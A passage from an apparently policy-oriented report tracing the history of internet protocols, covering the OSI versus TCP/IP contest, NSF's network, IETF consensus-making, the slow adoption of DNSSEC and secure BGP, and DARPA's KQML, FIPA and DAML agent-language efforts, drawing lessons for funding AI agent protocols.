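GOSIP applied only to new networks and major upgrades, so an agency could add machines to an existing TCP/IP network without converting it. An agency could also buy other protocols for the same network, and its head could grant a waiver if OSI would cost too much or interfere with the agency's work. NIST had no duty to enforce any of this. An agency could therefore buy OSI software to satisfy the rule and still use TCP/IP for its work. In January 1983, by contrast, the Pentagon had forced the move to TCP/IP by cutting off ARPANET hosts that still used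 the old protocol.

The rule lasted less than five years. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed it and let agencies choose among open, voluntary standards, including the IETF's.

### Why TCP/IP won

There are several explanations for TCP/IP's victory, and it is hard to tell how much each one contributed because they all predict the same outcome. Technical quality seems a weak explanation. The National Research Council could not choose between TCP and TP-4 on merit, and Marc Levilion, an IBM France engineer whom Russell interviewed, still thought OSI "much more complete" than TCP/IP.

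The delays that people usually blame for OSI's failure were mostly in the standards around its transport protocol, TP-4. The committees did argue over wording as minor as "you will comply" against "you should comply", but TP-4 was not especially late. It became a draft international standard in September 1983, nine months after the ARPANET switched to TCP, and manufacturers normally considered a draft at that stage ready to build from. In August 1990, Cerf and Mills still listed routing, network management and directory services as incomplete. Without a routing standard, customers could not easily join networks from different makers, which was OSI's purpose.

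According to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*, TCP/IP's clearest advantage was working code that the Pentagon had paid for and that ran on IBM's operating systems as well as Unix. The internet grew from 235 host computers in May 1982 to 1,961 in October 1985 and 56,000 in October 1988. Most of this growth came while official policy was moving towards OSI.

TCP/IP won industry support with little marketing. Dan Lynch, a consultant who had helped manage the 1983 switchover, invited equipment makers to a workshop on TCP/IP in August 1986, and 65 of them sent people. By 1987, more than 140 companies were offering or developing TCP/IP products. A well-funded industry consortium and General Motors' large technical staff backed OSI. A marketing manager at Ungermann-Bass, a network equipment maker, complained in 1987 that OSI had "no product", while TCP/IP had only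 "Dan Lynch and his answering machine" to promote it but many more customers and suppliers.

TCP/IP was also free. Anyone could download the internet's specifications, whereas ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time. Free code was worth much more to companies than free specifications. The price of ISO's documents can hardly have mattered to IBM, but a company usually needed twelve to eighteen months to write and test its own implementation before it could announce a product.

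Both OSI and TCP/IP had government support. European governments asked bidders for OSI, and the National Bureau of Standards gave technical help by building a laboratory to test TP-4 and producing a formal specification from which a computer could generate part of the code. But OSI's sponsors had nothing comparable to the networks that DARPA, and later NSF, paid for, where many people used TCP/IP every day and found its faults.

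These users probably made TCP/IP's lead permanent. In 1988 a university could reach tens of thousands of machines by installing TCP/IP, but hardly any by installing OSI. The Pentagon's money and its 1983 deadline better explain how TCP/IP got its first users, because this network effect depended on already having users.

OSI's veterans complain instead that the comparison was unfair, because they were trying to get rival companies and governments to agree, while Cerf and Kahn worked with a small group that DARPA paid. Bachman had recognized the difficulty in 1978, when he asked whether anyone could imagine ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations agreeing "within the foreseeable future". Russell concludes that openness defeated OSI, because its rules let every interested party take part and any of them could stall the process.

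The veterans have a point. TCP/IP's early designers had one main customer and no market to divide, so their success is poor evidence that a research agency could get competitors to agree. Many companies in the 1980s bought TCP/IP for their own private networks, so Russell goes too far when he calls OSI "the only game in town" for businesses of that period. His reason is that the publicly funded internet did not admit commercial traffic. Work on OSI did train a generation of network engineers, and parts of it are still in use, such as the format of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

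### From DARPA to the National Science Foundation

DARPA did not want to run a network for the public. In the early 1970s it offered the ARPANET to AT&T, which declined, and it then passed the network to the Defense Communications Agency. A working network needs money every year, which does not suit DARPA's short programmes and leaves less for new research. Its users also object when researchers interrupt the service to try something new. DARPA had no reason to serve universities that did no work for the Pentagon. Even the military's daily traffic was hard to combine with experiments, and after 1982 the Pentagon moved it to a separate network, MILNET, which took most of the ARPANET's capacity.

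Most American computer science departments therefore had no access to the ARPANET. In 1979 Landweber, at the University of Wisconsin, began organising a network for them. NSF agreed in 1981 to pay about $5 million over five years for the Computer Science Network, or CSNET, after which members' fees were to support it. Departments that only wanted email could collect it cheaply over an ordinary telephone line. Others ran TCP/IP over Telenet, a commercial packet network. Cerf, then at DARPA, had encouraged the organisers to use TCP/IP and offered a connection to the ARPANET. This cost DARPA little, and TCP/IP gained users whom DARPA did not have to fund.

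NSF faced a larger decision in 1985, when it planned a network to link its new supercomputer centres with universities. Dennis Jennings, the Irish computer scientist in charge of the programme, made TCP/IP compulsory. The choice was bold, since the National Research Council recommended that same year that the Pentagon move to TP-4. Many physicists already used a network based on the protocols of one computer maker, Digital. But TCP/IP was immediately available for machines from many makers, and campuses with Berkeley Unix already had it.

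The first NSFNET backbone, the long-distance part of the network, opened in 1986 at 56,000 bits per second and was soon overloaded. NSF then chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The new backbone opened in 1988 at 1.5 million bits per second, about 27 times as fast. NSF also supported regional networks that connected campuses to the backbone, and required universities that took its money to open their connections to all qualified users on campus. The Internet Society puts NSF's spending on the whole programme at about $200 million between 1986 and 1995, far more than the early ARPANET contracts.

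By 1990, when the Pentagon shut down the ARPANET, NSFNET had taken over its role. NSF adopted a protocol that already worked and made it available to ordinary scientists, whereas DARPA had set out to prove a new one.

### Opening the network to business

NSF's rules reserved the backbone for research and education. A company could join a regional network, but it could not send ordinary business traffic across the country on NSF's lines. NSF intended this restriction to create demand for private backbones. The new companies UUNET and PSINet were among those that built them, and in 1991 several providers began exchanging commercial traffic without using the NSF backbone. This may be why histories differ on when commercial use began. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), a study of the IETF, dates it to 1991, while Russell dates it to 1992, when NSF revised its policy.

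The remaining restrictions ended on 30 April 1995, when NSF retired its backbone. Regional networks then bought long-distance service from private carriers, and NSF helped set up exchange points where the carriers' networks met. By then the backbone had connected more than 50,000 networks, compared with a few hundred in 1988.

In the twenty years since DARPA gave up the ARPANET, public agencies had paid most of the operating costs. The private carriers entered a market that already had working protocols and millions of users. Some took risks on equipment and lines, but they did not have to persuade the first users to join.

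### How the IETF reaches agreement

The IETF began in January 1986 with a meeting of 21 people. Average attendance rose to 70 in 1987 and 103 in 1988, according to History of Computer Communications. The IETF came out of a task force under the board that advised the internet's government sponsors. Federal grants helped pay for its secretariat until the late 1990s. Anyone may take part, and participants speak as individuals, not for a country or company.

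A standard usually starts when participants identify a problem and get a steering group's approval to form a working group. Anybody can then post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. The working group discusses it mainly by email, and the draft expires after six months unless its authors revise it. The chair decides, without a formal vote, whether there is "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. After a last call for comments within the working group, the steering group reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for comments before publishing it.

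The IETF's process is simpler than ISO's, but it has not always been quick. By 1992 it was clear that the internet's 32-bit addresses would eventually run out. At an IETF meeting that July, some of the internet's leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol with longer addresses as a replacement for IP. Hundreds of engineers protested, and several of the leaders lost their positions. The IETF defined its own replacement, IP version 6, in 1996. By Russell's figures, it still carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. Like OSI, it was held back because a very large number of users already had a protocol that worked.

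Commercial success changed the IETF as well. Companies and other private organisations supplied about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. A company gains if the IETF adopts a design that its products already use, and loses if it has to redesign them. A company may therefore benefit from holding out for its preferred design, even when a quick decision would benefit every participant.

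Simcoe tested this idea on 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He measured the commercial stakes by the share of .com and .net organisations on each group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He measured the time to agreement from a draft's first version to its last, and it averaged 774 days for drafts that became standards.

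Working groups with more companies might also be slower for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but lack its endorsement as standards. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents, so if commercial participation delays only the standards, conflict over the result is a likely cause.

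The study's main estimate was that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. For the 30-point rise across the IETF, this comes to 234 days, or about eight months. By the study's coefficients, a 30-point rise was associated with standards taking about 135 days longer and the other documents taking about 99 days less. Attributing the full eight months to the conflict therefore assumes that standards would otherwise have sped up as much as the other documents did.

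Simcoe's alternative estimates ranged from 4.2 days per point, when the study looked at standards alone, to 12.3 days, when it corrected for drafts that may have changed track because they met resistance. The estimate was 5.4 days when the study compared only documents from the same working group, which removes lasting differences between groups. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is consistent. The effect was strongest for protocols close to applications, where companies were bringing out new products, and weaker for the older protocols underneath.

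In Simcoe's model, some delay in setting a standard is useful because the technology improves while the committee argues. The study did not measure whether users were better or worse off, but it does suggest that the internet succeeded partly because many of its key protocols were settled before companies had much to gain or lose from them. This favours public funding at an early stage. It gives weaker support to a public agency that starts on protocols for AI agents now, when companies already have products to defend and the IETF has taken up the subject.

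## Secure routing and secure names: research on repairing the internet's protocols

DARPA's money helped TCP/IP at a time when few organisations had an older network they wanted to keep. Two later repairs to the internet's protocols were harder to get started, because their supporters had to persuade thousands of organisations whose networks already worked. One repair is to the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. The other is to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as nist.gov into a numerical address. Neither protocol originally let a receiver check whether a message was true, which is consistent with the absence of security from Clark's list of goals.

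### Two ways to reach the wrong machine

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. A network uses BGP to announce the blocks of addresses it can deliver to. Its neighbours pass the announcement on, and each adds its own number to a list called the path. In the original protocol, a router has no way to check that the network at the start of the path holds the addresses. A typing error or a deliberately false announcement by one company can therefore pull in traffic meant for another.

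DNS has a similar weakness. When a customer types in a bank's name, the customer's computer asks a resolver, a server that the internet provider usually runs. The resolver asks the bank's name server and stores the answer for a while. If an attacker gets a forged answer to the resolver before the real one arrives, everyone who uses that resolver may land on a copy of the bank's site until the stored answer expires.

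Steve Bellovin of AT&T's Bell Laboratories wrote a paper describing this attack in late 1990. According to the Internet Society's history of the repair, he showed it to government officials but kept it from the public until 1995, when he found a copy on a convicted hacker's file server. Digital signatures were the obvious remedy, but nobody pursued them in 1990. They took too much computing power and made messages too long, a patent covered the RSA method of signing, and the US government restricted exports of cryptography. DNS was also hard to change, an obstacle that outlasted most of the others.

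### Signed names

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Under DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), the bank signs its address records, and its name server sends the signature along with the answer. The resolver must also verify that the bank's public key is genuine, so the operator of .com signs a fingerprint of that key, and the operator of the root, the top of the naming system, signs a fingerprint of .com's key. A resolver that starts with only the root's key can verify each key in turn, down to the bank's. A forger without the bank's secret key can't produce a matching signature, so the resolver rejects the forged answer.

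*Domain Name System Protocol Security Extensions* (Eastlake and Kaufman, 1994) proposed an early version of DNSSEC, and the IETF published the first standard in January 1997. That spring, Donald Eastlake was interviewed for *DNS* (1997), an article on the domain name system's weaknesses. He said that owners of names still had to create keys, operators of name servers had to send signed answers, and software companies had to make resolvers check them. The article reported no known plans by any company to add those checks.

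DARPA's funding of DNSSEC is best documented for software. According to *The History of BIND*, published by ISC, the organisation that maintained BIND, a DARPA grant paid for the first version of this widely used name server program at Berkeley in the early 1980s. By the late 1990s the old code was too unreliable to support new features such as DNSSEC. In August 1998 DARPA awarded a contract to TIS, a security research laboratory, to rewrite BIND with ISC, according to a paper from GIAC, a security certification body. Contemporary news reports put the contract at $1.4 million. DARPA-funded software had also helped spread TCP/IP, through Berkeley Unix. But a university that installed TCP/IP could immediately reach other machines, while an operator who turned on DNSSEC in 1999 gained almost nothing because hardly anyone was checking signatures.

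The Internet Society's contributors recall that early adopters deployed DNSSEC because they thought it was right, while most others waited for a business case. That case was hard to make because companies hit by forged DNS answers kept quiet to protect their brands. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky publicised a much more practical form of the attack, which overcame some of the inertia. The US government then signed .gov to meet a deadline of February 2009, with technical help from NIST (2009). The root zone followed in 2010, sixteen years after the draft.

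In 2024, roughly a third of the world's internet users had resolvers that checked DNSSEC signatures, but only a small percentage of .com names were signed. Schemes for identifying AI agents through DNS would have the same gap.

### Signed routes, and a false announcement

The ambitious design for secure routing was Secure BGP (S-BGP), developed by Stephen Kent's group at BBN, the company that had built the ARPANET's IMPs. Kent writes in *Securing the Border Gateway Protocol* that BBN developed it "under DARPA sponsorship". *Secure Border Gateway Protocol (S-BGP)*, by Kent, Lynn and colleagues, describes how the group tried its prototype on CAIRN, a DARPA test network.

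Suppose network 100 belongs to a hospital that holds a block of 1,024 addresses. It announces the block to its provider, network 200, which passes the announcement to network 300. Network 300 now has the path "200, 100". The operator of network 900, which also connects to network 300, wants the hospital's traffic.

1. Network 900 announces the block as its own, with the path "900". Routers generally prefer a shorter path if nothing else separates two routes, so 300 starts sending the hospital's traffic to 900.
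2. S-BGP stops this with an address attestation, a statement signed by the hospital that only network 100 may originate the block. A certificate, which follows the chain by which registries hand out addresses, proves that the block is the hospital's. The router at 300 sees that the path starts at 900 and rejects the announcement.
3. Network 900 tries again with the path "900, 100", as if it were the hospital's provider. The path now starts at the right network, so the address attestation raises no objection.
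4. The route attestations stop the second attempt. Each network signs the path so far together with the number of the network it is sending the announcement to. The hospital signed an announcement to 200. Network 900 can copy that signature, but it can't make one that names 900, because it lacks the hospital's key.

A router chooses the route to the smaller, more specific block of addresses, even if the path is longer. Network 900 could therefore announce only 256 of the hospital's addresses and receive traffic sent to them from anywhere. Engineers from service providers raised this problem at a workshop in October 2002, and BBN changed the address attestation so that an owner could specify the smallest block that a network may announce.

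The IETF later separated the two checks. Its standards of 2012 and 2013 cover the first, now called route origin validation. An address holder publishes a signed record of which network may originate a block and how small the announced pieces may be. These records depend on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system for certifying addresses that reuses the certificate format from S-BGP. *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017) set out the second check, BGPsec, about two decades after the first work on S-BGP. Even BGPsec proves only that the announcement travelled along the stated path, and the data may still take a different one.

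In August 2022, thieves exploited the gap between the checks by announcing 256 of Amazon's addresses with a forged Amazon network number at the start of the path. Amazon's signed record allowed address blocks that small, so the origin check marked the announcement valid. According to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026), the false route lasted about two and a half hours and helped the thieves steal roughly $235,000 from users of a cryptocurrency service.

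### Why nobody bought S-BGP

DARPA did try to get S-BGP adopted. After the prototype it gave BBN a second contract, from August 2000 to January 2004, specifically for moving the protocol into the internet. Kent, Lynn and Seo (2004), in *Transitioning Secure Border Gateway Protocol (S-BGP) into the Internet*, the final report on that contract, is unusually candid for a document addressed to a sponsor. (The budget code on its cover belongs to applied research in the Pentagon's accounts, so DARPA's figures for basic research would miss this work.)

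The group saw from the start that deploying S-BGP would be difficult, and called it "a classic chicken-and-egg problem". S-BGP needed address registries to issue certificates, router makers to build it in and carriers to switch it on. None of them could justify the expense until some of the others had acted. BBN tried to reduce the expense for early adopters by writing a reference implementation, tools for network operators and software for the registries.

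Genuity, a large carrier, agreed to test the system and received the software in April 2002. But the industry was in a slump and Genuity couldn't spare the staff. It later went bankrupt. The Pentagon's network agency also agreed to run tests but never found the time. At the October workshop, half a dozen influential engineers arrived sceptical, but most left thinking S-BGP could be viable. In January 2003 DARPA's Douglas Maughan recognised the project for "Excellence in Industrial Research".

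There were also technical obstacles. Most routers in service had too little memory, and many could not take more. Until Cisco supplied a fix, some of its routers cut off any unfamiliar field at 256 bytes, which destroyed the signatures. Unfamiliar fields can still cause trouble on a network with equipment from many makers. *Beyond Origin Validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2025 one malformed field set off more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds, partly because some routers dropped their connections when they received it.

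But better routers alone would not have led to S-BGP's adoption. Kent and colleagues report that many carriers, router makers and government agencies called secure routing very important, but other problems were more urgent and there was "minimal demand from customers". Carriers wanted finished, supported products, which often cost many times as much to develop as a prototype. DARPA had paid for research, a specification and a reference implementation, but the project stalled at adoption.

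### Homeland Security takes over

In 2003 a White House strategy made secure routing and naming a national priority. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took up both, and its *Secure Protocols* describes the effort. NIST worked with DHS and with companies such as Cisco, Google and BBN on the IETF standards. Maughan, who had sponsored work on secure protocols at DARPA, moved to DHS and continued to sponsor it there.

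Research on secure routing received little money. By the time networks began to deploy RPKI, DHS had spent $3 million on the research behind it and about $1 million on adding security to BGP itself, according to LinuxSecurity's *Will Feds Mandate Internet Routing Security*, a summary of a trade press report. NSF had spent $200 million on lines, equipment and connections for the university network, and neither DARPA nor DHS made a purchase on that scale for secure routing.

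DARPA deserves credit for the S-BGP prototype and the attempt to spread S-BGP, and DHS for much of the American public funding of its successors. The acknowledgements in the BGPsec standard include Maughan among many reviewers but no funder. BBN's report mentions the National Security Agency as a possible user, interested in S-BGP for a military network.

### How far the repairs have spread

The two halves of S-BGP have fared very differently.

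| Measure | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with a signed origin record | 67.2% | July 2026 | Ipregistry |
| Measuring points where networks reject false origins | 26.6% | February 2026 | APNIC |
| Networks with a signed list of their providers | 2.5% | July 2026 | Ipregistry |
| Networks using BGPsec | Almost none | August 2026 | Servillo and colleagues |

Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reported that signed records first covered a majority of the older, 32-bit (IPv4) routes on 1 May 2024, twelve years after the standard was published. Counts vary with the method and place of measurement. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), which counts routes as seen from Japan, showed only 55% covered in October.

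Far fewer networks check the records than publish them. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), by APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that publishing a record is easy and safe, whereas a network that rejects announcements may drop legitimate traffic because of someone else's mistake in a record. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection.

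A network can also lose traffic to a false route it has rejected, if it sends the data through a neighbour that accepted the route. The hijack doesn't appear in the network's own routing tables. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) examines this danger and cites an estimate that false announcements of smaller address blocks would still succeed 40% of the time if 60% of networks checked route origins.

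The picture is less bleak when measured by traffic instead of by number of networks, because a few large carriers handle so much of the traffic. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the network monitoring company Kentik, found that announcements with a false or mistaken origin rarely reach more than a third of the internet. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) followed test messages to addresses with such announcements. Each day, on average, 45.4% of the 438 address blocks whose routes passed through Angola Cables, an international carrier, had at least one test message go towards the wrong network. The carrier then appears to have tightened its checks, and the figure fell to 5.0% within about a week.

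### Why the path check stalled

BGPsec offers early adopters much less. Kent and colleagues found that announcements in November 2003 had passed through an average of 3.2 networks. If half of all networks, scattered at random, adopted BGPsec, only one in eight three-network paths would have signatures all the way along. If a tenth adopted it, only one in a thousand would. Adoption that began with large carriers would do better, because they sit on many paths, but a single network without BGPsec would still leave a path only partly signed. During early adoption, routers also can't reject unsigned announcements without rejecting nearly all the legitimate ones, so an attacker can get around BGPsec by leaving the signatures out.

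Origin validation doesn't require such a chain. The address holder publishes one record, and any network that checks it gets some benefit, regardless of what the networks in between do. Servillo and colleagues describe the general problem as one where individual networks bear the costs but the benefits are collective. They conclude from the past fifteen years that a design networks can adopt gradually works better than a stronger one that every network must adopt.

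A newer proposal, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), follows that lesson. Each network signs a list of its providers. The hospital's list would name 200 and not 900, so other networks could reject the forged path "900, 100" without needing a signature from every network along the way. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that the number of networks with such a list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025. The number passed 2,200 in July 2026.

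### What a research funder can change

A research funder can influence this choice of design. DARPA could have asked early which part of S-BGP would be worth having if only a tenth of networks used it, and used its second contract to fund that part. This is easier to see now than in 2000, and BBN did plan for gradual deployment. Still, anyone funding protocols between AI agents could reasonably require that a protocol benefit its first adopters as well as be technically sound.

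Funders can also make adoption easier. Of the organisations registered for RPKI with ARIN, the North American address registry, 98% let it run the certificate system for them (ARIN, 2026). Few would probably have built their own. BBN's tools and the BIND rewrite were also attempts to save operators work, but a grant that ends with the prototype does not cover the most expensive part of the work.

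Research funding can't ensure that customers will demand the result. Governments can sometimes be such customers, as with .gov, but they are often slow to adopt the repairs themselves. The share of government organisations registered for RPKI at ARIN rose from 7.6% in early 2025 to 20.0% a year later, after a White House push that the national cyber director described to Federal News Network as "getting our own house in order".

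China moved much faster once its national address registry published origin records for the country's main carriers. Kentik reports that coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. The standard had been ready for fourteen years, and a few very large carriers held most of the addresses. The records protect those addresses wherever other networks check the records. The Chinese carriers' own customers will be protected from false routes only when the carriers start checking too.

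## KQML and DAML: DARPA's agent languages of the 1990s and 2000s

DARPA has funded protocols for software agents before. In the 1990s it helped pay for KQML, a language in which programs could exchange queries and information. In 2000 it started DAML, a programme to make web pages readable by agents. Both had a problem that secure routing did not, because agents were supposed to exchange information about anything from share prices to military transport, whereas a BGP announcement contains a few kinds of fact, all defined in advance.

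### The Knowledge Sharing Effort

In the 1980s AI researchers built many expert systems, programs that give advice on a subject, such as faults in electronic circuits, by applying rules to a store of facts called a knowledge base. Writing a knowledge base took a lot of skilled work. In *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (1991), Neches, Fikes and colleagues complained that almost every new system needed a new knowledge base, even when another team had already covered the same subject. DARPA had made a similar case for the ARPANET in the 1960s.

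The Knowledge Sharing Effort began around 1990. Its sponsors were DARPA, the Air Force's research office, NSF and the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, a non-profit that Robert Kahn had founded after leaving DARPA. Dozens of researchers from universities and companies took part over about five years. Tim Finin, one of KQML's designers, and his co-author Labrou called the funding "relatively modest" in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*.

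The participants split into four working groups. The first designed the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a common language based on formal logic, to make translation between knowledge bases easier. Translating directly between ten different languages takes 90 one-way translators, but only 20 are needed if each language is translated into and out of KIF. Translating out of KIF proved harder than translating into it. Patil, Fikes and colleagues explain in *The DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort* that KIF can express the same fact in many equivalent forms, and a translator will recognise only some of them. A second group worked on shared vocabularies, and a third on removing arbitrary differences between closely related languages. The fourth wrote the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) for messages between running programs.

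### A question and an answer in KQML

Suppose a program that plans military shipments needs to know how deep the water is at a certain pier, and another program has a database of harbours. The planner sends this message:

```
(ask-one
  :sender      planner
  :receiver    harbour-db
  :reply-with  q1
  :language    KIF
  :ontology    harbours
  :content     (depth pier-7 ?d))
```

The database program replies:

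```
(tell
  :sender       harbour-db
  :receiver     planner
  :in-reply-to  q1
  :language     KIF
  :ontology     harbours
  :content      (depth pier-7 40))
```

The brackets come from Lisp, a programming language popular in AI, which researchers used to write the first KQML software. The opening word names the speech act, a philosophical term for an act performed by speaking, such as asking, asserting or ordering. KQML's designers called these opening words performatives.

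| Part of the question | Value | What the database program must know |
|---|---|---|
| Speech act | ask-one | That the sender wants one answer, not a list |
| Sender and receiver | planner, harbour-db | Which network address belongs to "planner" |
| Reply label | q1 | That it must repeat the label in its answer |
| Content language | KIF | How to read KIF, where "?d" marks the unknown value |
| Shared vocabulary (ontology) | harbours | What "depth" measures, and in which unit |

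KQML specifies very little of what is in the right-hand column. KQML software reads the content only far enough to find where it ends. The designers deliberately left each pair of agents to find a common language and vocabulary. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) reports a strong body of opinion that it was "too early to standardize on any representation language". If the harbour database records depths in feet and the planner reads them as metres, the planner will send a large ship to a pier with only 12 metres of water, even if both programs follow KQML correctly.

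According to *Evaluation of KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Mayfield, Labrou and Finin, 1996), KQML had about two dozen reserved performatives. The planner could use "subscribe", for example, to ask for a new message whenever the depth changed. An agent that could not handle a message could reply "sorry". Agents did not have to support every performative, and a group of agents could add new ones if they agreed on the meanings.

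A planner that did not know which agent to ask could turn to a facilitator, an agent that kept a register of what other agents could answer. It could ask the facilitator to fetch the answer ("broker"), to pass the question to a suitable agent that would reply directly to the planner ("recruit"), or to name a suitable agent ("recommend"). KQML did not specify how agents should find a facilitator. In one early project, the programmers gave every agent the location of a single central facilitator at the start. For a national network, Finin and colleagues suggested a hierarchy of names like the one in DNS.

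DARPA also paid for working code. Under a contract that ran from September 1993 to June 1997, according to Lockheed Martin's *Intelligent Agent Integration Technology* (1998), the company wrote KQML software and used it to link agents at three sites over the internet in a demonstration of military transport planning. In an earlier test, a message and its reply took about 50 milliseconds, as fast as the usual way for one Lisp program to call another. Speed was therefore not the obstacle. The report's list of places that received the software consists of other DARPA projects, unnamed "other sites" and Lockheed Martin's own work. (As with the second S-BGP contract, the budget code is one for applied research.)

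### What the critics found wrong

KQML's original specification explained its performatives only partly, and in ordinary English. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, a 1996 paper partly funded by DARPA, Smith and Cohen objected that designers could not be sure they were giving a performative the same meaning. They also repeated an earlier criticism by Cohen and a colleague that the long list of performatives could be reduced to two kinds of act, requests and assertions.

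Two careful programmers could disagree about whether "tell" means that the depth sent by the harbour database is correct or only that the database's files contain it. They could also disagree about whether the database may "tell" the planner something the planner never asked about. Labrou and Finin later wrote formal definitions, under which an agent may "tell" only if it knows that the receiver wants to know. The database could then answer a question about pier 7 but could not use "tell" to warn the planner, unasked, that the pier had silted up. Labrou and Finin noticed this problem and suggested another performative to fix it.

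Meanwhile, KQML split into dialects. A DARPA programme on computer-aided teaching made KQML one of its required communication standards, which led more companies to adopt it. One of them, Teknowledge, developed its own variant. Lockheed Martin counted this as progress, and it did widen KQML's use, but a standard that each new user adapts does not let programs from unrelated developers communicate. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) cites computer scientist Munindar Singh's judgement that attempts to standardise agent communication on KQML failed.

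Vague definitions were only part of the reason. Labrou and Finin blame much of the trouble on duller matters that the specification did not cover, such as how to name agents, register them and queue their messages. Every project built its own software for these jobs, and small differences between the versions often stopped systems that used the same language from working together. Since Finin had helped to design KQML, this is credible testimony. It also suggests that better definitions alone would not have been enough. (*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) also blames "heavyweight XML-style encodings", but KQML messages did not use XML, the text format now common on the web. Labrou and Finin in fact recommended XML as an improvement.)

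### FIPA's stricter language

The main rival to KQML came from industry, through the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which was set up in Switzerland in 1996. Leonardo Chiariglione, an Italian engineer who had led the MPEG standards for digital video, dates the idea for FIPA to December 1995 in *A guided tour to FIPA* (1997). Its most active early members were European and Asian companies, including Siemens, NEC, British Telecom and France Télécom. By January 2000 FIPA had 56 members from 17 countries.

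FIPA's agent communication language looked almost the same as KQML on the page. The difference was that FIPA defined each speech act in formal logic from the start. Under its definition, the harbour database may "inform" the planner that the depth is 40 only if:

1. the database believes that the depth is 40; and
2. it does not believe that the planner already has any knowledge or opinion of whether this is so.

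The definition also includes the effect the sender intends, that the planner will believe the depth is 40, but the planner does not have to believe it.

These rules are precise, but an outsider can't check whether an agent obeys them. Someone with a recording of TCP traffic can see whether a host resent a missing segment, but can't tell from a recording of FIPA messages what the database believed when it sent them. Even the database's source code may not show this, because a program can answer questions from a table of depths without containing anything that is clearly a belief. Labrou and Finin add that the logics behind the definitions often have no efficient implementation, so programmers tended to follow their own intuition about what a message meant, which was how the trouble with KQML had started.

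Belief-based rules also suit cooperation better than business. Smith and Cohen's definitions assume that no agent wants another to believe something false, which is reasonable for agents on one team but not for a buyer and a seller. Even an honest seller violates FIPA's second condition by repeating the agreed price to close a deal, because the buyer already knows the price.

One alternative was to define messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) argues that a fixed list of message types rarely fits an application, and that developers then add undocumented meanings. Singh would have designers define messages for each application in terms of commitments. For example, a message quoting a price of $5 until Friday could commit the seller to accept $5 until then. If the seller refuses on Thursday, anyone with a copy of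 the messages can see that it broke the commitment, whatever the seller believed. Labrou and Finin favoured a related remedy, agreed sequences of messages for tasks such as auctions, because these also concern behaviour that others can observe.

FIPA (2002) gave its message format "Standard" status in December 2002, and in June 2005 the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, accepted FIPA as one of its standards committees. Seven years later, Huget (2012), in *FIPA wants you!*, was still appealing for members to help turn the specifications into IEEE standards.

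KQML and FIPA's language are both still used in software for building systems of agents. The toolkit JADE handles FIPA messages, and Jason, a programming language for agents, uses some of KQML's performatives. In such systems one team can choose the vocabulary for all the agents, which avoids the problem the languages were meant to solve.

### DAML: web pages for agents

By 2000 the web held far more information than any knowledge base, nearly all of it for human readers. A harbour's web page might specify that "40 ft" should appear in bold, but not that it is the depth at a particular pier. James Hendler, a University of Maryland professor then working as a DARPA programme manager, proposed the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) to add such information in a form programs could use. DARPA wanted agents to "dynamically identify and understand information sources". In *The DARPA agent markup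 language*, Lassila, van Harmelen and colleagues expected the work to lead to the next major generation of web technology, with much more communication between machines.

The central idea was the ontology, which the Knowledge Sharing Effort had also used. An ontology defines the terms of a subject and the relations between them, in a form that a program can reason with. A very small one might contain a single rule, the first of these statements, which an agent can combine with two facts from a harbour's web page:

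1. Every tanker is a ship.
2. The *Marlin* is a tanker.
3. The *Marlin* is due at pier 7 on Friday.

An agent can infer that a ship is due at pier 7 on Friday, although the harbour's page never uses the word "ship". If the agent needs a pier with no ships due that day, it will rule out pier 7. In DAML, the words "tanker" and "ship" would also be web addresses, so an agent could look up their definitions and tell whether two sites meant the same thing by them.

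The inference works only if the agent and the site use the same ontology, or if someone has written rules that connect their two ontologies. Writing those rules can be difficult even when both ontologies are well made. In an example from Neches and colleagues, one knowledge base divides all objects into physical and abstract ones, while another divides them into things that can be taken apart, things that can't, conscious beings and things without consciousness. No simple list of synonyms would translate one into the other.

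Marking up pages was also extra work. In *DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)*, Hendler writes that the machine-readable description of his home page was in a separate file, in a notation "hard for humans to read, but great for machines". A site owner who followed his example would have to write every fact twice and keep the two versions consistent.

### From DAML to OWL

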